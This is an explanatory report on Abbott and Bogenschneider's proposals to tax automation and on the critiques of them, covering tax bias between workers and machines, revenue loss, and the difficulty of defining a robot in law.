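# Critiques of Abbott and Bogenschneider's Robot Tax Proposals

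## What Abbott and Bogenschneider proposed

A robot tax is any tax rule meant to raise the tax cost of replacing workers with machines or software. Reducing the tax deduction for factory equipment to slow automation counts, as does charging firms extra when they automate jobs, so a robot tax need not be a charge on a machine. Abbott and Bogenschneider (2017) argued in a working paper, *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, that tax systems favour machines over workers and that governments lose revenue when machines replace people. They proposed five remedies. The *Harvard Law & Policy Review* published the finished article under the same title (Abbott and Bogenschneider, 2018).

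Abbott and Bogenschneider both taught law at the University of Surrey in England at the time. Ryan Abbott holds degrees in medicine and law, and the publications on the University of Surrey's *Professor Ryan Abbott* page share the principle that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. This principle often favours machines. For instance, Abbott complains that laws penalise self-driving vehicles even where they may be safer than human drivers. But he thinks tax law is biased in favour of machines over people, and discusses this in a chapter of his book *The Reasonable Robot* (Abbott 2020). Bret Bogenschneider is the tax specialist of the pair. In *How America was Tricked on Tax Policy*, he attacks the view that governments should tax labour much more heavily than capital, meaning the machines, buildings and other assets that firms own.

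The working paper followed four weeks of public argument. In January 2017 a European Parliament committee put forward a report by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, titled *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). A clause in its preamble suggested that legislators examine a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using one, to fund support and retraining for displaced workers. On 16 February the full Parliament passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123, but the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), omits the clause. Members therefore rejected only a proposal to study a tax. Abbott and Bogenschneider wrote that Parliament had cited a fear of stifling innovation, but Prodhan (2017), who covered the vote for Reuters, attributes that fear to the robotics industry.

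The next day the news site Quartz published an interview with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, transcribed in Delaney (2017), *Bill Gates*. Gates observed that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income and social security taxes, and said that if a robot takes over the job, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". He was willing to slow the adoption of robots somewhat, and he wanted the revenue to pay for work that people do well, such as caring for the elderly and teaching smaller classes.

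Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the idea "profoundly misguided". Summers (2017), in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, asked why anyone should single out robots when boarding-pass kiosks and word processors also save labour. He gave the example of 50 people who can build robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop them, he argued, when society could instead take the extra output and use other taxes to protect the workers who lose their jobs. He thought a robot tax risked becoming "protectionism against progress".

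That charge assumes that a robot tax would put machines at a disadvantage. Abbott and Bogenschneider argue that machines already have a tax advantage, and that a rule that only removes it protects nobody. Their case therefore depends on how the tax system works now.

### The tax terms

A firm pays corporate tax on its profit, and a deduction is a cost it may subtract before the tax applies. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, a $1,000 deduction saves the firm $210. Firms deduct wages in the year they pay them. Equipment lasts longer, so firms ordinarily spread its cost over its working life, which accountants call depreciation. For example, a $1,000 machine that lasts five years gives a deduction of $200 a year. Under *accelerated depreciation*, the firm deducts the cost faster than the machine loses value, say $500 in the first year. *Expensing* is the extreme case, in which the firm deducts the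 whole $1,000 in the year of purchase.

The deductions add up to $1,000 whichever method the firm uses, but the firm gains by taking them sooner because of *present value*, which is what a future payment is worth today at a given interest rate. At 5 per cent, $105 due in a year is worth $100 now, so a tax saving this year is worth more than the same saving five years later.

A *payroll tax* is a tax on wages that employers and employees both pay to fund social insurance. Abbott and Bogenschneider call it a wage tax. In the United States it is 12.4 per cent of salary for Social Security and 2.9 per cent for Medicare, so a $40,000 salary produces $6,120 in tax, half from the employer and half from the employee. Economists use the term *tax incidence* to describe who ends up poorer because of a tax, which is not always the party that hands over the money. If an employer holds down pay to recover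 its half, the worker bears both halves.

*Tax neutrality* means that taxes do not change a firm's choice between a worker and a machine. If the worker is cheaper before tax, the worker is still cheaper after it. *Imputed salary* is the wage a human would have earned for a robot's work, so a robot that takes over a $40,000 job has an imputed salary of $40,000. The term comes from the work of Xavier Oberson, a tax scholar who shares Abbott and Bogenschneider's aim but not their method, and who treats imputed salary as a possible tax base.

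### The argument

Abbott and Bogenschneider's reasoning runs in five steps.

1. Most tax revenue comes from labour. Of the nearly $3 trillion that the US Internal Revenue Service collected in 2015, individual income taxes made up 49.8 per cent, employment taxes 35.2 per cent and business income taxes 11.7 per cent. Some individual income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, so labour's share is lower than the first two figures together suggest, though it is still the larger part.
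2. A firm that replaces a worker with a machine escapes taxes. It owes no payroll tax on the job. It can often deduct the machine's cost early, while it deducts wages only as it pays them. It also avoids part of the burden of indirect taxes, meaning sales tax and value-added tax. Workers are consumers, and employers have to pay them somewhat more to cover those taxes, whereas a machine buys nothing. Governments often exempt business machinery from sales tax as well.
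3. Taxes therefore cause some automation that would not otherwise pay.
4. Government revenue falls when a machine replaces a worker, because taxes on company profits do not rise enough to fill the gap. The authors thought the loss could reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year, or even trillions.
5. The tax system should therefore be at least neutral between workers and machines, and automation should not be allowed to shrink revenue.

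The article illustrates the third step with an example. A robot costs $50,000 over some period, counting purchase, upkeep and electricity. A worker who produces the same output costs $45,000 over that period, counting wages, healthcare and retirement funding. Before tax, the worker is $5,000 cheaper. But the robot brings tax benefits that the worker does not, and these cut its cost to $40,000, so the firm automates to save $5,000.

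The government gives up $10,000 in tax benefits, but the firm gains only $5,000. The other $5,000 is wasted on the extra cost of doing the job the more expensive way.

Let R be the robot's cost before tax, W the worker's cost and B the robot's tax advantage. Taxes change the firm's decision only when 0 < R − W < B. In the example, R − W is $5,000 and B is $10,000, so taxes lead the firm to automate. If the robot had cost $60,000, the firm would have kept the worker despite the tax benefit. If it had cost $40,000 before tax, as in a companion example in the article, the firm would have automated under any neutral system. Abbott and Bogenschneider stipulate the $10,000 rather than deriving it from tax rates, and they do not estimate how many jobs fall within the range where taxes change the decision. The example therefore shows that a tax bias can cause wasteful automation, but not how often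 it does.

The complaint that taxes distort firms' choices is also separate from the complaint about lost revenue. If a firm would replace a worker with a robot even without a tax advantage, taxes haven't distorted its choice, but the government still loses the worker's taxes. A critic who showed that the tax system doesn't favour robots would therefore refute the efficiency argument but not the revenue argument. In *How Tax Policy Favors Robots over Workers*, their plain-language summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Abbott and Bogenschneider conceded that tax neutrality would not restore the lost revenue, and that restoring it might require a fundamental rethinking of how governments tax labour and capital.

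Abbott and Bogenschneider also allowed for tax policy that went beyond neutrality. Governments tax alcohol and tobacco heavily to discourage their use, and legislators who wanted to slow automation, as Gates did, could adopt stronger versions of the same proposals.

### The five options

Despite the paper's title, none of the five options makes a robot a taxpayer. As a commentary on the Gates interview in The Conversation pointed out, a government can no more tax a robot than any other inanimate object. When Abbott and Bogenschneider write that "robots are simply not taxpayers", they are describing a gap in the tax base, which they propose to fill with revenue from firms. Four of their options would raise taxes on some or all firms, and the other would lower taxes on firms that employ people.

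Abbott and Bogenschneider first proposed limiting the deductions for automated equipment. Tax law already withdraws some benefits as income rises. In the United States at the time, for example, a single person with an income above $80,000 could not deduct student loan interest. Similarly, a firm whose level of automation passed a set threshold would lose part of its depreciation on automated equipment. States could also refuse sales tax exemptions on such equipment outright, which they considered simpler. They cited South Korea's 2017 plan to cut a tax incentive for automation equipment as a partial precedent. The Treasury would have to write detailed rules for measuring a firm's level of automation, and a country that acted alone might see multinationals invest elsewhere. Even if the measure worked, they admitted, it would not rebuild the payroll tax base that pays for social insurance.

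The *automation tax* is an extra levy on firms whose layoffs the government attributes to automation. It is modeled on American unemployment insurance, in which many states rate employers by their layoffs and charge higher contributions to those with more. Under the proposal, the federal government would collect layoff data from the states, the Treasury would decide which layoffs were due to automation, and the firms responsible would pay more. Abbott and Bogenschneider conceded that this would raise many firms' effective tax rates and complicate the tax system, both of which make a country less attractive to investors. They also recognized that firms might rush through layoffs while legislators were still debating the bill, so they proposed measuring employment from a date before the law takes effect, which they called a practical necessity. They did not discuss firms that are automated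 from the start, which would escape a tax triggered by layoffs because they have no workers to lay off.

Tax preferences for human workers would achieve neutrality by extending tax benefits to employment that match those for machines, rather than taking the machines' benefits away. The government could repeal the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare contributions, so that a firm owed no payroll tax on a worker or on a robot. It could also let firms deduct future wages early, to match accelerated depreciation, and add an offset for indirect taxes. This option would be the easiest on business but the hardest on the budget, because it would worsen the loss of tax revenue. Contributions from employers, employees and the self-employed supply about 34.6 per cent of net federal tax collections, and Abbott and Bogenschneider acknowledged that repealing the employer's share would hasten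 the insolvency of Social Security unless the government found the money elsewhere.

Abbott and Bogenschneider proposed a *corporate self-employment tax* for firms with little human labour, to replace the payroll taxes that the firms and their missing workers would have paid. It resembles the Social Security tax that self-employed people in the United States pay on their own earnings, since no employer pays a share for them. A firm would owe the tax if its ratio of profits to total wages exceeded a limit that the Treasury set for its industry. If the limit were $2 of profit for each $1 of pay, a firm with $10 million in profit and a $2 million wage bill would owe the tax, but a rival with the same profit and an $8 million wage bill would not.

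The technology writer William Meisel had earlier proposed a similar tax based on revenue per employee, arguing that firms can manipulate profits more easily than sales. Abbott and Bogenschneider preferred to use profits because a sales test would fall hardest on businesses like discount retailers, which have high sales but thin margins. Unlike the automation tax, a tax based on either ratio would apply to firms that never hired anyone.

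Abbott and Bogenschneider's last proposal was a significantly higher corporate tax rate, to shift the tax burden from labour towards capital in general. They argued, counter-intuitively, that multinationals may then have more reason to invest in high-tax countries, because a higher rate makes the deductions they can use there more valuable. A $1,000 deduction saves a firm $350 at 35 per cent, the top US rate until the end of 2017, but $210 at the 21 per cent rate that replaced it. A higher rate also makes accelerated depreciation a stronger incentive to automate, so they wanted any increase to accompany their other proposals. They acknowledged that a high rate might deter investors, that firms might pass the cost on to workers or consumers, and that the increase might be politically impossible. The increase would also fall on every profitable firm, including those that automate nothing.

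The article recommends "some combination" of the five and gives no rate or threshold for any of them. Much of the later dispute concerns how to design these measures rather than the general direction of reform. Somers reported on a public debate between Abbott and Ryan Avent, an economics columnist for *The Economist* who opposed taxing robots. Both agreed that the tax burden should shift from labour to capital, and the audience judged Avent the winner. In his follow-up article, Bogenschneider (2020) acknowledged that many researchers had answered no to the question in the original title.

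## Does the tax system favour robots over workers?

Abbott and Bogenschneider's call for neutrality has no purpose if the tax system is already neutral. Daniel Hemel, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (2020) that the pair had not shown that it favours robots. They had thanked him for his comments on their article. Hemel wanted the case for taxing capital to rest on a stronger argument than a supposed bias towards robots, and he was not defending low taxes on the owners of capital.

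### The choice of baseline

Hemel's first objection concerns the word "favours", which makes sense only in comparison with a neutral tax system. The two main candidates for a neutral system are an income tax and a consumption tax. An income tax, in economists' strict sense, applies to what a person consumes plus any change in her wealth, so it taxes both wages and the later return on savings. A consumption tax does not tax savings until the saver spends them.

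In Hemel's illustration, Lisa earns $10, saves it for one period at 10 per cent interest and then spends it. Under a 40 per cent income tax she saves $6, earns 60 cents, pays 24 cents of that in tax and ends with $6.36. Under a 40 per cent consumption tax she saves the full $10, withdraws $11, pays $4.40 and ends with $6.60. If the government taxes wages at 40 per cent and interest at 20 per cent, which is closer to what the United States does, she ends with $6.48. This third system favours capital compared with the income tax and penalises it compared with the consumption tax, so calling it biased towards capital assumes that income is the right thing to tax.

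Bogenschneider (2020), in *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?*, replied that he and Abbott were describing the existing tax system, in which firms lawfully claim deductions to shrink their taxable income. Hemel never disputed that firms do this, so the reply does not answer his objection. But his objection defeats only the argument that capital pays lower rates than labour, that robots are capital, and that taxes must therefore favour robots. It does not defeat Abbott and Bogenschneider's separate claim that a robot can cost more than a worker before tax and less after it. As Hemel acknowledged, the baseline for that claim is a world without taxes, and its truth does not depend on which tax base one prefers.

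### The seven-year example

To support that claim, Abbott and Bogenschneider compared a robot that costs $100,000 and lasts seven years with an employee who earns a total of $100,000 over the same period. With accelerated depreciation, the firm might deduct $50,000 of the robot's cost in the first year, $30,000 in the second and $10,000 in the third. It can deduct only a seventh of the wages each year. Both sets of deductions total $100,000 over the seven years, but the firm gets the robot's sooner.

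Hemel pointed out that the robot and the worker do not cost the same to begin with. The firm pays for the robot today, but pays the worker $14,285.71 a year. At 10 per cent interest, those wages have a present value of $69,548.82, which is the sum a firm would need to invest now to pay them all with nothing left over. A fair comparison therefore needs a robot that costs $69,548.82.

Hemel then assumed a tax on business cash flow that gave the robot the most generous treatment possible, expensing. A firm that buys the robot deducts its full cost of $69,548.82 at once. A firm that hires the worker can invest the same sum, deduct that investment at once and withdraw $14,285.71 a year to pay her. Each withdrawal counts as income, but the deduction for wages cancels it. The tax result is the same either way, so the firm picks whichever option is cheaper before tax. He concluded that taxes would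 affect the choice only if robots received better treatment than other investments.

Bogenschneider's best answer is that many other investments do receive worse tax treatment. If the firm puts the wage money into a financial asset, such as a bond, it cannot deduct the purchase and owes tax on the interest. He also argued that a firm that put the money into machinery would do even better if it also replaced the worker and claimed deductions on both machines. But here he was comparing unequal outlays, because the firm would be buying two machines instead of one.

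Neither article calculates how much the tax on interest matters. The calculation below is this report's own and uses Hemel's figures and the 21 per cent US corporate tax rate. It assumes that the firm has enough profit to use its deductions and pays wages at the end of each year.

- The robot costs $69,548.82, and expensing saves the firm 21 per cent of that, so the cost after tax is about $54,940.
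- Each year's wage costs the firm $11,285.71 after the deduction. The firm's savings earn 10 per cent but lose 21 per cent of the interest to tax, so they grow at 7.9 per cent. To cover seven years of wages it must set aside $11,285.71 × (1 − 1.079⁻⁷) ÷ 0.079, or about $58,960.

The robot and the worker cost the same before tax, but the robot is about $4,020 cheaper after tax. The firm would choose the robot at any price below about $74,630, so taxes change the decision when the robot costs up to 7 per cent more than the worker before tax. At 2 per cent interest, the after-tax gap shrinks to about $1,190, because early deductions are worth less when interest rates are low.

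Hemel's result holds again if the firm puts the wage money into other expensed equipment that earns 10 per cent, because the deduction on that equipment cuts the firm's outlay to $54,940, the same as for the robot. The answer therefore depends on what the firm would otherwise do with its cash. Abbott and Bogenschneider wrote in a footnote that the benefit arises when a firm has cash on its balance sheet earning a low return, and that most large corporations hold a lot of cash. This claim is narrower than the one in their main text, because it applies to a company holding bonds and bank deposits, and much less to one with other machines to buy.

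### Payroll tax

The employer's half of payroll tax on a $40,000 job is $3,060 a year, which Abbott and Bogenschneider count as a saving from automation. Hemel doubted that the saving exists. The standard view among economists is that US employees bear the whole payroll tax through lower pay. On that view, the job would pay $43,060 if there were no employer's contribution, so the firm would spend the same amount either way and gain nothing by avoiding the tax.

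Hemel also noted that Social Security contributions earn workers a pension, up to a point, so they are partly delayed pay. He accepted, citing research, that employers might bear some of the tax, but thought anyone who blamed payroll taxes for automation had to explain why the standard view was wrong.

Bogenschneider answered four of Hemel's positions, but not this one. It can be answered for at least some jobs, because an employer can't lower pay below the legal minimum and so bears its half of the tax on a minimum-wage worker in full. Fast-food work, one of Abbott and Bogenschneider's examples, often pays the minimum wage. They quoted a former head of McDonald's USA who said that a $35,000 robotic arm was cheaper than an inefficient employee bagging fries at $15 an hour. For better-paid workers, whose wages can adjust, those who claim a bias still have to prove it.

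### The engineers' labour

Hemel also questioned whether robots count as capital for the purposes of this argument. He imagined a bar, Moe's Tavern, that replaces its bartenders with machines. Little of the machines' price covers metal and plastic, and most of it pays engineers for design and software. The bar has in effect replaced one group of workers with another, and the government taxes the engineers' wages too, often at higher rates.

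Bogenschneider replied that tax law and accounting rules both treat a robot as a capital asset, which a firm typically buys from a manufacturer and then depreciates. This is correct, but it doesn't settle who ends up with the money. His other reply is stronger. The price of a robot includes the pay of the maker's engineers, who may work outside the United States, and the maker's profit on its patents and software. Multinationals can shift that profit abroad through transfer pricing, the prices that companies in the same group charge one another. For example, a US manufacturer reports less profit at home when it pays a Cayman Islands affiliate to use their group's software.

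The amount of tax included in a robot's price therefore depends on how that price is split between wages and profit, and on where each is earned. Neither side gave figures. Still, Hemel's point further weakens the payroll tax argument. If payroll taxes raise employers' labour costs, they also raise the cost of building robots, so a firm that automates avoids only part of the tax.

### Measured tax rates

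In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated the effective tax rates on labour and equipment. For labour, they added the average income tax rate of people below the 95th percentile of earnings, about 10 per cent, to the 15.3 per cent payroll tax. They also allowed for benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at about 65 cents for each dollar the employer spends. This gave an effective rate of 25.5 per cent, or 33.5 per cent if one counts the welfare payments that people lose when they take a job.

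For capital, they calculated how much tax reduces the return on an investment before it reaches the saver. This depends on corporate tax, personal taxes on dividends and interest, and how early the firm can deduct the purchase. They used the tax corporations actually paid instead of the official rate, and averaged across types of business and across debt and share finance. The effective rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to about 10 per cent in the 2010s, and more generous depreciation explains roughly half of that fall. After the 2017 tax law, the rate was about 5 per cent. It can drop below zero for a machine bought with borrowed money, because the firm deducts both the cost of the machine and the interest.

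They then asked which rates would serve the public best while raising the same revenue. In their model, the best rates were 18.22 per cent on labour and 26.65 per cent on capital, whereas the actual system taxes labour more heavily than capital. Moving to those rates would raise employment by 4.02 per cent, though the gain in welfare would equal only a 0.38 per cent rise in consumption. If Congress could not change the general rates, a robot tax of 10.15 per cent on tasks where people still have an advantage would raise employment by 1.14 per cent and reduce net output by 0.1 per cent. Output would fall so little because the tax stops what the economists call "so-so automation", in which a machine displaces a worker but is barely cheaper. Abbott and Bogenschneider's article gives an extreme case, in which a $50,000 robot replaces a $45,000 worker and so costs more than the worker did.

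These optimal rates rest on contestable assumptions. One is that savers respond only moderately to tax, with a 1 per cent rise in the share of returns they keep increasing the supply of capital by 0.65 per cent. The evidence for this comes from small economies such as Denmark and the Netherlands. Korinek (2020), in *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI*, describes a well-known theorem in which the best long-run tax on capital is zero, because taxing capital shrinks the stock of machines and eventually hurts workers too. He notes that the theorem's assumptions never fully hold, but it shows how much the optimal rate depends on what is assumed. Acemoglu and colleagues still found the tax system biased when they raised the capital response to 1 per cent, but many theoretical models assume an unlimited response. Their main model also leaves out Hemel's engineers, because households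 in it start with a stock of goods and turn some of them into machines, so nobody earns a taxed wage by building a robot.

Two Washington think tanks objected to the conclusions. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* criticised the economists' view that self-checkout machines displace cashiers without making anyone more productive, arguing that it ignores the other useful work those cashiers can do. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020) rejected the comparison of taxes on labour and machinery in a related report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, along with the report's call to tax machinery more. The Tax Foundation's objection concerns how much society loses from automation at the margin, and does not affect the measured gap between 25.5 and 5 per cent.

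The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, had published higher rates for capital. It used the official corporate rate and ignored the temporary rules that let firms deduct extra depreciation in the first year, because Congress might not renew them. The 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of most equipment at once only until the end of 2022, after which the share they could deduct at once fell each year. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on 4 July 2025, restored the full deduction for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025 and set no end date, so the deduction no longer depends on Congress renewing it. The Act also let firms deduct the cost of domestic research and software development immediately. The 5 per cent estimate is therefore a better guide to current law than the 10 per cent one.

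A lower tax rate on equipment reduces a firm's costs only slightly, because the tax applies to the return on a machine, not its whole cost. On Acemoglu and colleagues' figures, equipment loses 13.9 per cent of its value each year and has to earn shareholders 4.36 per cent. This report calculates from those figures, ignoring changes in equipment prices, that a $100 machine costs $18.74 a year to use at an effective tax rate of 10 per cent and $18.49 at 5 per cent, a saving of 1.4 per cent. The employer's half of payroll tax is 7.65 per cent of wages. If employers bear even a quarter of that half, or about 1.9 per cent of wages, it affects the choice between worker and robot more than cutting the rate on equipment from 10 to 5 per cent. The efficiency argument therefore depends more on who bears the payroll tax, a question Bogenschneider left unanswered, than on depreciation, which he defended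 at length.

### Lost revenue

Abbott and Bogenschneider's second complaint is that automation reduces public revenue. They started from a 2017 McKinsey Global Institute report, which found that existing technology could automate about half of all work activities and eliminate $2.7 trillion a year in US wages. They multiplied those wages by the share of income that workers pay in taxes of all kinds, which they put at 25 to 55 per cent, for an estimated revenue loss of about $0.7 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year.

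In the abstract of their working paper, Abbott and Bogenschneider described the lost tax revenue as "potentially trillions of dollars a year". The published abstract changed this to hundreds of billions, although the phrase "or even trillions" still appears in the body of the article. The lower figure is easier to defend, but the larger problem is the method, which assumes that firms automate everything they technically can, that no displaced worker finds another job, and that nobody pays tax on the money saved. If firms kept the entire $2.7 trillion as profit and paid 21 per cent tax on it, the government would recover $567 billion, and the loss would shrink to between $110 billion and $920 billion. That range is again the author's own rough arithmetic. It ignores the cost of the machines and the taxes that shareholders pay, and many corporations pay less than 21 per cent.

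Hemel thought automation might even raise tax revenue. If it moves income from bartenders to engineers, that income is taxed at higher rates. By his figures, the federal rate on an extra dollar of earnings runs from about 7 per cent for a low-paid worker without children to about 40 per cent for the highest earners. Robots may also take over untaxed cooking and laundry at home, or jobs paid in tips, which workers often fail to declare. He allowed one large exception for company founders, who can take their reward as shares that rise in value and may never pay personal tax on the gain. If payroll tax receipts fell while income tax receipts rose, Congress could transfer money to Social Security.

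Hemel's argument requires the income to stay with workers, but labour's share of US income had been falling for decades when he wrote. Acemoglu and colleagues report that it fell from 63 per cent in 1980 to 56 per cent in 2017 in private business outside farming. This decline is more consistent with Abbott and Bogenschneider's view that income moves to lightly taxed owners than with Hemel's view that it moves to well-paid engineers, though the figures do not show that automation caused it.

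Tax revenue can rise even as it shrinks as a share of the economy. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled this for the European Union, where most governments also tax labour more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, automation raises output by 12 per cent and tax receipts by a smaller percentage. If public services such as health care and education expand with demand, the budget deficit grows by nearly 1 per cent of output, almost entirely because income has shifted towards capital. If governments hold services at their present level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 per cent of output. The model assumes that every displaced worker finds another job, so it leaves out the mass unemployment that worried Abbott and Bogenschneider. Its results suggest that, without mass unemployment, they were right that the tax base would fail to keep pace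 with the economy but wrong to expect revenue to fall.

Korinek considered the extreme case, in which machines do everything so cheaply that a person's work no longer earns enough to keep her alive. Governments would then need far more revenue to support people just as their main source of it disappeared. He also argued that taxing wages becomes wasteful well before that point, because a worker near subsistence needs all her pay to go on working, much as a machine needs maintenance. But new technology creates more than it destroys, so workers must lose less than others gain. Korinek proposed that governments identify those who gain and tax them, beginning with landowners in places such as Silicon Valley, since a tax on land does not reduce the amount of it.

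## Can the law define a robot, or avoid having to?

Even if governments should tax automation more, someone has to write the rule, and Robert Kovacev, an American tax lawyer, thinks most proposals fail at this step. In *A Taxing Dilemma* (2020), he observed that scholars had argued at length about whether a robot tax was good policy, but few had drafted one as a statute. He wanted any statute to specify whether "robot" covers every labour-saving machine, including cash machines, and how much autonomy the machine must have. He also wanted it to specify whether software alone counts, and whether the tax applies to a machine that helps a person work without replacing her.

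In a passage of *Taxing the Robots* (2019) that Bogenschneider quotes, the law professor Orly Mazur asked whether the term "robot" includes bots that perform tasks online, or algorithms that let a computer work as a doctor, lawyer or architect. Her examples suggest that a narrow definition would miss software that replaces professionals. Tatiana Falcao raised the opposite worry in the title of a 2018 article, *Should My Dishwasher Pay a Robot Tax?*, which suggests that a broad definition would cover household appliances.

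### Three definitions and four hard cases

The law could define a robot by its physical form, its autonomy or whether it replaces a worker. The table applies each test to a restaurant's dishwashing machine, a spreadsheet, a self-checkout kiosk and an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) that a firm rents by the month.

| | Has a physical body | Acts autonomously | Replaces a worker |
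|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | Yes | No, it runs a fixed cycle | Only if the restaurant would otherwise employ someone to wash up |
| Spreadsheet | No | No | It took over clerks' arithmetic, but few firms could now say whose |
| Checkout kiosk | Yes | Barely, since the customer does the scanning | Partly, though much of the cashier's work passes to the customer |
| Rented AI agent | No | Yes | Depends on the firm |

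Physical form is the least useful test, because it includes dishwashers but not software agents. A 2016 study for the European Parliament combined form with autonomy, defining a "smart autonomous robot" as one that gathers data through sensors or connections, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings and has a physical support. Requiring a physical support excludes all of Mazur's software.

An autonomy test handles the agent better, but judges may struggle to apply it. Kovacev cites a 1987 Maryland case about Chuck E. Cheese, a pizza chain where a mechanical mouse and other mechanical characters play music. The state taxed restaurants that provided a performance, and it billed the owner of three branches. The court ruled that a pre-programmed robot has no skill, and so can't "perform" music any more than a jukebox can. Kovacev asked what the court would do with a mouse that composed its own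 songs, and doubted that judges have the technical knowledge to draw the line. An autonomy test could also exempt the factory welding arm, the machine most people picture when they hear "robot", because an arm that repeats a programmed path has about as much autonomy as the pre-programmed mouse.

Defining a robot as a machine that replaces workers comes closest to Abbott and Bogenschneider's concern, but inspecting a machine cannot show whether it replaces anyone. The economists Julien Daubanes and Pierre-Yves Yanni explain in Durán-Cabré, Daubanes and colleagues (2019), *The Taxation of Robots*, that most jobs mix tasks that are easy to automate with tasks that need social intelligence or dexterity. A tax authority would therefore have to estimate how far a machine substitutes for workers and how far it makes them more productive, and the same machine can do both in one office.

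### What happened when legislators tried

Kovacev examined the few attempts to draft a statute. A 2017 Italian bill would have raised corporate tax by one percentage point for companies whose production was "predominantly" run by AI systems and robotics. It defined neither term and gave no method for dividing a company's output between people and machines. Parliament referred the bill to a committee and took no further action.

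Legislators wrote a better definition when they chose one kind of machine. A bill in the Swiss canton of Geneva, also from 2017, would have charged shops 10,000 francs a month for each automated cashier, which it defined as a payment device that customers can use without staff. Kovacev thought this reasonably precise, though he disliked the tax and saw no reason why cashiers deserved more protection than other workers. That bill stalled in committee too.

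In 2017, Nevada enacted a tax of 3 per cent of the fare on rides that a network company arranges in fully autonomous vehicles. The statute defines these vehicles using levels 4 and 5 of an engineering standard for driving automation. San Francisco's draft used plainer words, covering any vehicle with technology that can drive it without a person's active physical control, whether or not the technology is switched on. Kovacev pointed out that ordinary cruise control arguably fits that description. The engineering standard avoids this problem, but a judge might have to choose between rival expert witnesses to apply it.

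From these attempts he drew two designs he considered tolerable. One is a narrow tax on a machine that is easy to define and hard to move, such as a robot barista, which has to be near its customers. This tax would do little for workers in other trades, and he expected interest groups to lobby over which machines to include. The other design ties tax breaks to the wages a firm pays. The United States used to cap a deduction for domestic producers at half of their wage bill, so a firm with no employees got nothing. Such a rule needs no definition of a robot, though it might lead firms to hire people they don't need. Printers at American newspapers once did similarly unneeded work, setting duplicate advertisements by hand under an agreement with publishers after machines had taken over the task.

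### What the five options have to identify

Kovacev's second design resembles Abbott and Bogenschneider's tax preferences for human workers, and it shows that the definition problem affects some of their options more than others. Only the limit on deductions for automated equipment requires officials to identify a machine, while the automation tax requires them to identify the cause of a layoff. Tax preferences for workers, the corporate self-employment tax and a higher corporate rate depend on profits and wages, which firms already report.

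Restricting depreciation deductions doesn't affect firms that rent AI, a gap that has become more important as more firms do so. A firm that pays $2,000 a month for an AI agent owns nothing to depreciate and deducts each fee as it falls due, just as it deducts wages. The supplier does depreciate its servers, but they serve many customers and may be in another country. Legislators could disallow the deduction for the fee instead, but officials would then have to separate payments for AI agents from payments for ordinary software and from the bills of an accountancy firm whose staff use AI.

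Renting also weakens the case for the limit. A firm that rents gets no early deduction, so its only tax advantage is avoiding payroll tax, unless the supplier passes on its own tax savings through a lower fee.

The options that use only profits and wages avoid these difficulties but are less precise. The corporate self-employment tax in the earlier example applies above $2 of profit for each $1 of pay. A firm with $10 million in profit and an $8 million wage bill is well below that limit. If it moves $6 million of that work to a contractor at the same cost, its ratio rises from 1.25 to 5 and it owes the tax, even though no work has been automated. A firm that earns most of its income from patents would also have a high ratio. The Treasury could allow for this by setting a different limit for each industry, as Abbott and Bogenschneider proposed. But if it based the limit on the industry's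 average, the limit would rise as the whole industry automated, and firms that automated at the same pace as their industry could avoid the tax.

### Moe's Tavern and Bart's Taproom

The automation tax depends on the hardest fact to establish, which is whether automation caused a layoff. Hemel remarked that layoffs "rarely announce themselves as 'automation-induced'", and he argued that the tax would burden the wrong businesses even if officials could trace the cause of every one. In his example, Moe's Tavern replaces one of its bartenders with a robotic martini maker, while the new Bart's Taproom opens with a fleet of robots and never hires anyone. Only Moe's pays the tax, which gives its fully automated rival an advantage. Hemel thought the tax as likely to speed up the decline of businesses that still employ people as to slow the loss of jobs.

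He also mentions the video rental shops that lost tens of thousands of jobs to Netflix and other streaming services, though he uses them to make a point about the pace of change. The example also shows another problem with the automation tax, because the shops laid people off but other companies had brought in the technology. Taxing the shops would hit the businesses that had lost to streaming, while the streaming services would have no layoffs of their own on which to base a tax.

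Bogenschneider's point-by-point reply to Hemel does not address this comparison. The best answer is in the original article, whose proposed corporate self-employment tax would apply to Bart's as soon as it made a profit with almost no wage bill. That defends the package of five options but not the automation tax, which adds little to the self-employment tax except a penalty for having once employed people.

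### Do owners already classify their machines?

Bogenschneider answered the general complaint that robots are too hard to identify. Tax law already requires owners to classify machines by how they use them. A restaurant owner can depreciate a dishwasher in her restaurant as a business asset, but not the same model in her home. Owners report the classification themselves, and the Internal Revenue Service checks it during audits. He saw no reason to treat an android differently. He added that the tax system handles other awkward questions, such as whether a farm is a business or a hobby and whether a room counts as a home office.

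This is a good reply to Falcao's dishwasher example, and it shows that a blurred boundary is no reason to abandon a tax. But while an auditor can classify a dishwasher's use by checking where it stands and whose plates go into it, to decide whether it replaced a worker she has to work out whom the restaurant would have employed without it. Kovacev gives two cases that inspecting the machine would not settle: a firm that buys a robot and dismisses nobody, and a firm that lays off low-skilled staff but hires skilled people to work with the robot.

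Tax authorities do sometimes judge what would have happened under different circumstances. In transfer pricing disputes, they ask what unrelated companies would have charged each other, and Kovacev lists cases involving Amazon and Medtronic that took years to litigate. Authorities could therefore judge whether a robot replaced a worker, but transfer pricing, the nearest precedent, is one of the most expensive parts of tax law.

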